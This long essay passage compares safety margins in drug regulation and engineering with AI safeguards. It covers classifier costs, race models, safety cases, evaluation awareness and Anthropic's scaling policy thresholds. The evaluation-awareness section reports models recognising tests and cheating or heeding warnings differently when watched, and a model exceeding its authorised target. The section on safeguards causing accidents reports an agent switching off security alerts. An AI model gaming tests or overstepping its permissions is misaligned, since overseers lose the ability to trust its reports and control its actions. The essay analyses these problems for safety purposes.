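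The harm from caution is harder to see when a product never reaches the market. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure this harm for drugs. Before 1962, manufacturers in the United States had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had a limited time to object. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, Congress also required manufacturers to prove that a new drug worked, removed the time limit, and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people.

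The number of new drugs, not counting combinations and copies of existing ones, fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To find out how much of this drop the law had caused, Peltzman used data from before 1962 to build a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the law.

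He then estimated what patients had lost, using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay. His estimates for 1970 were:

- Patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared.
- They saved at most about $139 million a year on ineffective drugs, or $56 million if doctors gradually stop prescribing drugs that don't work.
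- They paid about $50 million a year more for other drugs, because these had less competition.

Peltzman concluded that the law's net effect was like a tax of 5–10% on all drug purchases. This estimate leaves out unusually harmful drugs, such as another thalidomide, and unusually beneficial ones. He analysed those in a separate study and thought that including them made the law look worse.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his model couldn't explain. Chemists might have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide had made doctors and manufacturers more careful whatever the law required. The researchers therefore compared the United States with Britain, which had a similar drug industry but looser rules until 1971. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research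 fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain.

They assumed that regulation caused none of the British decline and that the United States would have seen the same decline anyway. The remaining difference implied that the 1962 law had made each new drug 1.8 to 2.3 times as expensive to develop, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. Peltzman was therefore right that the law discouraged new drugs, but he probably overstated how much.

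*The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a later reply to Peltzman, argues that in an unregulated market, companies that run cheap, poor trials would drive out those that run good ones, because patients and doctors can't judge a drug's safety and effectiveness without good trials. If so, the FDA's requirements create some of the value that Peltzman measured, because they give doctors a reason to trust new drugs.

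The right amount of caution also differs between diseases. By convention, a drug passes a trial only if a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of doing as well. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated which threshold would minimize the total harm from passing useless drugs and failing useful ones. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the best threshold was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, even 2.5% was too lenient. A single standard for all drugs therefore denies some patients a useful treatment and exposes others to too much risk.

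### What AI safeguards cost

Some costs of AI safety are hard to measure, such as those of keeping a model's chain of thought readable, or of pausing training as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. The cost of a filter is easier to measure, and Anthropic has published figures for its constitutional classifiers, which check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of these classifiers are smaller language models. Another model generates their training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

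The first version used one filter to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. They also refused an extra 0.38% of conversations in a sample of 5,000, or about 19. An earlier prototype had refused far more.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four later systems:

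| System | Computing cost | User requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter first, then a better one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe first, then a filter for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Checking the request and answer together made it harder for attackers to hide a dangerous answer in code words, but it required a larger filter and raised the cost by half. The next system saved money by screening conversations with a cheap filter and sending only about 10% of them to the larger one. The last system replaced the cheap filter with a probe, a simple formula that detects signs of danger from numbers the main model already calculates while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing to run and sends about 5.5% of conversations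 to the larger filter.

The computing cost fell by more than 96% between the first and last systems in the table, and Anthropic's red teams found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in the last one. These costs are relative to the older filters, not the main model. If the older filters still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the newest would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two papers measured different systems.

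The last system refused slightly more requests than the two before it. A rate of 0.05% still means 500 refusals per million requests. Some of these requests were presumably dangerous and rightly refused, so the rate of wrong refusals is lower than that. But the probe was more likely than the other filters to flag harmless scientific questions, so biologists and chemists are probably refused wrongly more often than other users.

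The table also leaves out the cost of developing the filters. Red teams spent an estimated 1,700 hours attacking the last system, and Anthropic had earlier invited 405 people to attack the prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a successful method. A small developer that did the same work would pay far more per user than a large company, which can spread the cost over many users.

Cheaper filters can greatly improve safety. In the illustrative model, a company that bears a tenth of the loss leaves a 5% chance of an accident. If each unit of safety margin cost 96% less, the same company would choose to reduce that chance to about 0.2%, without any change in the law.

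### Why competition shrinks margins

A developer that spends an extra three months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. The best-known model of this problem comes from Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it. In this model, several companies race to build a very powerful AI system. Each has a fixed capability, which determines how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. That level is the chance that its system doesn't cause a disaster. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The company with the highest score wins the race, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

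Suppose two companies have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, know each other's strength and care only about winning. The race then goes as follows:

1. The weaker company can't win if both are equally careful, so it reduces its safety to 0 and scores 0.5.
2. The stronger company must keep its own score at 0.5 or just above, so it can afford a safety level of only about 0.4.
3. It wins with a 60% chance of disaster, though it would have preferred to be safe.

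The risk of disaster falls if losing is less bad for a company. Suppose each company values a rival's safe success half as much as its own. The stronger company can then choose a safety level of 0.8, which gives the weaker one an 80% chance of half the prize. To win, the weaker company would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, for less than a 40% chance of the full prize, so it gains nothing by trying, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. A windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, is meant to have this kind of effect.

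More competitors make the race more dangerous, because the leader usually has a smaller lead. If capabilities are spread randomly between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two companies and one sixth with five. If the companies also care only about winning, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two companies to 83% with five.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that one company takes the whole prize, every precaution slows development, and a disaster hurts everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) also assumes that careful developers pay more and move more slowly, but in its model the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety. That developer has more reason to be careful, because it bears the loss itself.

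*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a large shared disaster need not make companies slow down. A company that expects its rival to go ahead anyway faces the disaster whether or not it waits, and by waiting it also gives up the chance to win. In the paper's model, companies therefore deploy early however bad the disaster would be.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a competitor's interest. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning, that racing increases the risk of disaster, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. A developer or country might therefore do better by cooperating. All these arguments are theoretical, and none of the models measures how much safety AI companies have actually given up.

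### When reliability pays

Competition can also reward safety. Customers avoid products that fail, and businesses often pay more for a supplier they can trust. Peltzman found some evidence of this in drug sales before 1962. Drugs that medical experts later judged ineffective, or no better than a cheaper alternative, lost about 13% of their market share a year on average between their first and fourth years. The seller of a poor drug therefore had less time to earn back its investment.

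A company with many products has more to lose from an unsafe one. Grabowski and colleagues cite the economist Stanley Lebergott, who told the Senate that after thalidomide, leading manufacturers would no longer risk their reputation and their whole product range on a doubtful new drug. A representative of the drug company Eli Lilly said that manufacturers would have adopted many of the newer safety tests even without the law, to protect their reputation and avoid lawsuits.

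In the illustrative model, a good reputation increases the share of the loss that the company bears. If fear of losing customers raises that share from a tenth to a half, the company reduces the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. Reputation works best for failures that customers can see. Users soon notice an AI model that makes mistakes or refuses ordinary requests, but they can't tell whether its chance of causing a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million. The company's size also limits the share of the loss it can bear, since a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that in an accident that costs $1 trillion.

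An accident at one company also damages the rest of the industry, so competitors have a reason to watch one another, as American nuclear utilities do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. But a company deciding alone whether to pay for another month of tests has little reason to count its competitors' losses. Those losses affect its decision only if the competitors can inspect its work or make it pay, for example through shared insurance.

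## Can these methods be applied to AI systems?

In 2021 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that AI safety would succeed if it adopted the practices of other engineering fields. He called the refusal to do so "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of very smart people had ever made. A year later he asked for a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how an AI system should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes replies that these practices can't currently be applied to advanced AI, but that nobody can make it safe without them.

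### What high-reliability engineering needs

Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. He didn't build high-reliability systems himself, but his colleagues did, including a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He describes their method, which depends on four things:

- a specification of exactly what the product must do, such as report a quantity at fixed intervals with no more than a stated amount of noise
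- a known environment, including the temperatures, vibrations, loads and attacks that the product must withstand
- a predictive model, which lets engineers calculate from the properties of the parts how the whole will perform
- tests that check the model, by producing many measurements to compare with its predictions.

Suppose engineers calculate that a beam will bend 4 millimetres under a test load, but it bends 6. The beam passes a simple strength test because it hasn't broken, but the engineers now know that their calculation is wrong somewhere and that they can't trust it for loads they haven't tried.

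Byrnes argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have none of the four. By AGI he means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company on its own for years. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written a specification for its cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AGI would also work on tasks that nobody has yet imagined, in a world that it and other AI systems were changing. No theory predicts what a trained model will do in such a world. A safe test can't reproduce the situation either, because that would require giving the AI real power.

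The Parker sensor also went into conditions nobody could fully reproduce, and it worked the first time. Its engineers understood it well enough to predict how it would behave beyond their tests. Byrnes thinks AI needs the same kind of understanding, because an AGI that gets a chance to seize power irreversibly must behave well the first time. He suggests the specification would have to describe the AI's motives rather than its individual actions, and says he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification.

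Developers might hope to reach powerful AI safely in small steps. Byrnes compares this to checking whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere by first exploding one with a tenth of the yield, then one with a fifth. The fairness of the comparison depends on whether small failures come before large ones. An overloaded bridge may sag before it collapses, but an AI that behaves well only because it lacks the power to do otherwise might give no warning. Byrnes's argument is weaker for today's models. Commenters on the post point out that developers already write long specifications for their chatbots, and that the models mostly follow them.

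### Can engineers do without a full specification?

Engineers may not need to specify everything a system should do if they can specify what must not happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer known for her research on software accidents, developed a method of hazard analysis called STPA that works this way:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
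2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the people involved.
3. For each control action, they ask when it would be dangerous to take it, leave it out, mistime it or stop it too early.
4. They look for possible causes and add constraints to prevent them.

One commenter gives the example of a device that lightning must not strike. The hazard is being outside during a thunderstorm, so the engineers make sure that never happens. For an AI agent that maintains a customer database, a hazard would be the ability to delete records that have no backup. The company can withhold permission to delete a record until it is backed up, without specifying how the agent should do the rest of its work.

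The method only helps with hazards that the analysts can name and control. A simple program can check that a backup exists, but it can't detect whether an agent's advice is misleading. Byrnes makes a related point about the proposal that an AGI should simply obey the law. A capable system would find loopholes in the letter of any list of prohibitions, and if it reliably followed the spirit, the list would need only one item, "Don't do bad things." Nobody knows how to guarantee that a system will follow either the letter or the spirit. I find this convincing for rules that the model has to interpret itself, but less so for limits that other equipment enforces, such as access permissions or a switch that cuts the power to a data centre, because these don't depend on the model's interpretation.

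Another commenter would start with narrow tasks, such as making a model resist a particular kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour. He distinguishes reliability, which means doing a specific thing in a specific situation, from robustness, which means still doing it when the situation changes. Nobody has yet made a language model that users can't jailbreak (trick into breaking its rules), so he considers these models more reliable than robust.

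A reliability figure of 99.99% holds only within the system's operating envelope, and starting with narrow tasks works if somebody can keep the system inside it. An AI that only writes mathematical proofs, which a separate program checks, could stay within such limits. A general assistant can't stay within them because its users can type anything and companies earn more by widening its uses.

Engineers also build reliable systems from unreliable parts. A third commenter suggests that if 99.9% of the AI agents in a data centre behave well, developers could use redundancy to contain the rest. As with backup pumps, how well this works depends on how often the parts fail together. Suppose three AI checkers each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, and a tenth of those misses come from a blind spot that all three share. They will fail together about once in 10,000, and adding a fourth checker with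 the same blind spot won't help. Copies of one model probably share many blind spots, and an unfamiliar situation could confuse all of them at once. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider independently developed backups useful for safety, but note that engineers can rarely show how much they help.

### What AI safety cases leave out

Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They describe how engineers assure a critical system, such as an autopilot, in eight steps:

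1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the pilots.
2. State what the system must do, such as hold the altitude within a certain range.
3. Look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. Set safety requirements, such as a maximum failure rate.
5. Check that the requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
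7. Build it and verify that it meets the requirements.
8. Write a safety case, which outsiders can challenge.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification (step 7). The causes were in earlier steps, as with the 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. For AI, almost every step is difficult. Developers can't do steps 6 and 7 well because they don't know in detail how a trained model works. Steps 1 to 5 are hard because the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what customers will use it for. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers work through representative uses with the companies that build the applications.

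They see three ways in which AI assurance might go wrong:

- It may address the wrong risks. The commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 focus on extreme harm from malicious users, and neglect the harm that mediocre AI could do when it is used everywhere.
- Its techniques may be too weak. Red teaming gives little confidence, and relying on further training of the same model to fix what it finds "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".
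- Developers may fail to explain to the public what they are claiming.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards to make up for weak techniques. A guard is a separate component, simple enough to verify thoroughly, that checks what the main system does and can stop it. For example, a nuclear reactor's protection system can check whether the core is safe using only a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure. An AI agent that pays invoices could have a similar guard that blocks large payments and payments to unknown accounts. But no short list of measurements shows whether a written answer is dangerous. Developers therefore use filters such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are themselves trained models and almost as hard to verify as the model they check.

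*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed so far. Most of them deal with the decision to release a finished model, whereas a safety case in other industries starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. A typical AI safety case rests on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. It includes little about how the developer chose the training data and methods, or what will happen if a problem appears after release.

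Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis inconsistent. One influential proposal counts only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and they ask whether training a model towards a slightly wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the model can do that much harm. They recommend a hazard log, which records each hazard and what the developer has done about it. For biological weapons, the log might record that the training data contain dangerous knowledge and that the developer trained the model to refuse requests for it and added a filter. It would also record who accepted the remaining risk.

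These are good recommendations, but evidence from development is probably less useful for AI than for aircraft. Developers usually have to run a model to see how a change in training affected it, so they still get much of their evidence by testing behaviour.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A steel sample may be stronger than the steel in the bridge, but it can't detect a test and behave differently. The closest precedent in engineering is the Volkswagen diesel scandal of 2015. Software in the cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, whereas AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

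This undermines the failure bound, which holds only if the tests represent real use. If a model behaves differently in use, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, by examining its internal calculations, or by showing it transcripts and asking which ones come from tests. They usually score the transcript method with AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tested twelve models this way and summarised earlier results in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for its recent models, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*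 (2026) gives some from OpenAI.

| Year | Measurement | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentions being tested, in tests for scheming | Up to a third of runs | Li and colleagues |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 says that it is being tested | Rose from 20% to 80% during training | Li and colleagues |
| 2025 | Nine frontier models sort transcripts | AUROC up to 0.83, or 0.95 for agents' tasks | Li and colleagues |
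| 2026 | Twelve models sort newer transcripts | AUROC 0.76 to 0.89 | Li and colleagues |
| 2026 | Six models' reasoning mentions being tested | 57–84% of test cases, 5–24% of real ones | Infobae |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2's internal awareness of a test shapes a choice | 43% of audit transcripts, against 32–36% for three earlier models | cheema |

The 2025 and 2026 sorting scores aren't directly comparable because the transcripts differ, but each company's newest model scored highest among its models. Each method also has its own bias. Asking a model directly may make it look more aware than it would be unprompted, and its chain of thought may leave out what it has noticed.

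Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. But Ivanov quotes a system card reporting that misaligned behaviour increased moderately when Anthropic suppressed an internal signal of test awareness in one Claude model.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings they came across in tests and in similar real situations. All six respected the warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae. Agents that correctly guessed what the test measured succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions. In a separate experiment, telling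 the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately.

A small experiment suggests otherwise. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative.

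These results suggest that the error in safety tests can go in either direction and differs between models, so developers cannot correct for it with a fixed factor, as they could if tests always made models look twice as safe as they are. Even a perfect score needs careful interpretation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for an earlier model. A week after release, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

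Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real transcripts. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) notes that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Anthropic withheld some full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model kept recognising the tests, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model for the same reason.

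Monitoring real use avoids much of the problem, as it did with Volkswagen's cars, but it finds failures only after they may have caused harm. Outside scrutiny of the tests may also help. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and study how well the company's tests capture behaviour such as deception.

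### Can safeguards cause accidents?

Every monitor, filter and backup is one more part that can fail or interfere with the others. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In such systems, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned, and one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Adding safeguards can increase the complexity, hide faults from operators, or encourage them to take more risks.

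An unplanned interaction caused the partial meltdown of the Fermi 1 reactor in 1966. A metal plate that the builders had added late in construction as an extra safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Infobae describes a milder unplanned interaction at OpenAI. A user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and switched off the security alerts.

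Other researchers, including Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers. These organisations ran complex, fast-moving operations for years with very few serious accidents. Their staff trained constantly, reported small errors and checked each other's work, and even junior people could stop an operation. In a 1993 book on the safety of US nuclear weapons, Scott Sagan compared their theory with Perrow's. He found many near-accidents behind an apparently excellent record, and thought Perrow's theory explained them better.

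Perrow's theory is hard to refute, since its defenders can always say that a system with no accidents so far will have one later. But the evidence for high-reliability organisations comes mostly from crews that repeat the same tasks with equipment that changes slowly. AI developers replace their models every few months, so their staff have less time to learn how each one fails.

The two theories together are more useful for choosing safeguards than for deciding whether to have any. Bloomfield and Rushby advise that safeguards should reduce tight coupling and complexity, not add to them. Delaying an agent's large payments by a day loosens the coupling by giving people time to notice a mistake. Letting a second agent rewrite the first one's work could also catch errors, but it adds interactions that somebody has to understand.

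### When the stakes are existential

Some people fear that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. Feakins and colleagues point out that such outcomes are hard to handle in an ordinary risk assessment, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If the severity is effectively infinite, even a negligible probability makes the risk infinite, and any sacrifice to prevent it looks justified.

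They answer with the British "as low as reasonably practicable" principle and its test of gross disproportion. I don't think this solves the problem by itself, because the test still compares costs with benefits, and no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. Treating any chance of disaster as outweighing everything else would also rule out both waiting and going ahead, since a long delay might prevent a catastrophe but might also let a less careful developer get ahead and cause one.

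When a possible loss is very large but finite, the value of a safety measure depends on how much it reduces the probability of that loss. A measure that reduces the chance of killing all eight billion people by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. A measure that reduces it by only one in a trillion saves less than a hundredth of a life on average. The disaster is equally terrible in both cases, so a claim about probability needs separate evidence.

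Researchers have to gather that evidence before a catastrophe happens, because Byrnes's argument about the first attempt implies that a record of past catastrophes may come too late. A catastrophe would require several things to happen, and researchers can investigate many of them separately. They can test whether a model can break into computer networks, whether it tries to escape its limits when a task gives it a reason to, and whether the safeguards stop it. The results can show which scenarios have become more plausible and which safeguards would reduce the risk most for their cost. They won't give a precise probability, especially if the model recognises the tests, and a lack of evidence for danger doesn't show that the danger is small.

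## What margins do AI developers keep now, and what do the rules require?

AI developers can keep a safety margin around a capability threshold by strengthening their safeguards while a model's test scores are still some way below the level they fear. They can't calculate the point at which a model becomes dangerous the way an engineer calculates the load that breaks a beam. The size of the margin depends on how wrong the scores might be.

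### How a margin around a threshold works

Suppose experts think a model could seriously help an attacker once its real ability reaches 70 on a 100-point test of dangerous skills. The test may miss some of that ability, so a developer that waited for a score of 70 could act too late. The developer therefore sets a lower warning level, tests the model repeatedly during development, and adds safeguards as soon as a score reaches that level.

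Now suppose the model scores 45. The developer makes three allowances:

- 10 points for weak elicitation, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do
- 8 points for later improvement, because users may find better instructions or connect the model to better tools
- 5 points for chance variation in the score.

Adding the allowances to the score gives 68, just under the danger level. Subtracting them from 70 gives a warning level of 47.

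Engineers often combine errors differently, because independent errors rarely all reach their worst values together. They square the allowances, add the squares and take the square root. Here that gives a combined allowance of √(100 + 64 + 25), or about 14, and an upper estimate of 59.

Suppose the developer adds another 5 points in case the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Simple addition now gives 73, which is above the threshold, while the square root method gives about 60, which is below it. The model therefore gets stronger safeguards only if the developer uses simple addition.

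The square root method is too optimistic here because it assumes every error is equally likely to raise or lower the result. That is true of chance variation, but weak elicitation nearly always hides ability, and better tools nearly always add some. A developer could instead add the expected part of each error directly and use the square root method only for the uncertain parts. If weak elicitation hides 5 points on average, give or take 5, and later improvement adds 4, give or take 4, the expected ability is 54. Combining the uncertain parts with the 5 points of chance variation gives about 8, for an upper estimate of 62. The table treats the fourth allowance the same way, as 2.5 points, give or take 2.5.

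| Method | Three allowances | Four allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Add them all | 68 | 73 |
| Treat them as independent errors | 59 | 60 |
| Add the expected parts and combine the uncertain parts | 62 | 65 |

The errors may also share a cause. A rushed team draws out less of the model's ability and so leaves more for users to discover. If the errors grow together, simply adding them is more accurate. Adding them is also safer when a developer doesn't know how closely they are connected, though it means some harmless models get unnecessary safeguards.

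The margin must also cover growth between tests. If scores rise by 4 points a month and the developer tests every three months, a model that just passes one test can gain 12 points before the next. If scores rise twice as fast, the model can gain 24 points. The developer then has to test twice as often or lower the warning level by another 12 points.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic once had a numerical margin of this kind. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months and each time their effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing needed to train a model of the same ability without any improvement in training methods. The tests were supposed to give a warning while there was still a sixfold buffer before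 the real danger.

The buffer was larger than the test interval so that testers would have some time to finish while training continued. A model that passed one test just below the warning level could grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level.

If a test gave a warning, Anthropic would respond as follows:

1. If the stronger safeguards were ready, it would switch them on and continue.
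2. If they weren't, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If the test had been too cautious, it would write a better one. If the model really was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place.
4. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

Faster progress shortens such a buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, it takes about seven and a half months to grow fourfold and almost ten to grow sixfold, which leaves the testers a little over two months. At double the rate of progress, which in the same example means 81-fold growth in a year, they have about one month.

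Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog to its current policy, the science of testing was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also lists several ways it fell short during the policy's first year. It completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model write a chain of thought or choosing the best of several attempts. In one domain, it hadn't designed the tests to establish a sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe.

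Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement for a written case that the threshold was "sufficiently far away", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company also extended the three-month interval to six months because frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to improve their methods. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post, accepts six months for now but warns against relying on tests up to six months old once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster. It also acknowledges that testing every final model before release is expensive and encourages developers to rush the tests.

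Anthropic had good reason to stop claiming a precision it didn't have, but the change made its margin harder for outsiders to check. They can't easily tell whether "sufficiently far away" means the same thing this year as last year. No theory supported the aircraft factor of 1.5 when engineers adopted it, but anyone could check whether a design met it, and everyone would notice if a manufacturer reduced it.

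### What replaced the buffer

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. Version 3.4, from July, requires a risk report every three to six months. The report must describe the models' abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis.

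The policy also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Under those recommendations, a developer at each threshold should make "a strong argument" that its models won't lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone, because a careful company that stopped might leave the field to less careful ones. It does promise to delay development if it has a significant lead, or if all competitors with comparable models can show that they have contained the risk. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

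Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an idea of how such an argument works. One part deals with misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend, and argues in layers. It says that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also says that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If a model tried to cause a catastrophe anyway, the report argues, the safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of harm.

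Like backup pumps, several layers provide a large margin only if they don't fail together. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations. This could be a shared weakness, because a model that recognises tests could hide both its abilities and its goals.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but it worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

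### How close was Anthropic to its own threshold?

The threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult it is to keep a margin without a warning level. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts it as met if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, which requires several things:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, compared with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
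- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- A continuation of the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026. Under the July version, the threshold isn't met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of a process in which AI rapidly improves itself, and admitted that this had been difficult to define. The explanation is reasonable, but a company that redefines a threshold while approaching it makes its margin harder for others to judge.

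In the August risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

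According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. The newsletter lists a bot as its second author, so its account deserves some caution.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR separately estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The true figure could therefore be on either side of the threshold of 2. A structural engineer would have used a figure near the cautious end of the interval, and 2.8 is well above the threshold. The comparison isn't exact, because METR measured only the change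 in speed and Anthropic's definition has further conditions, but METR also attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Outsiders had even less chance of seeing how close the threshold was. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7 and rose to about 1.9 when the latest unreleased models were included. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

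On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, which Zinner quotes, the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model didn't seem to meet the threshold, though the company wasn't certain.

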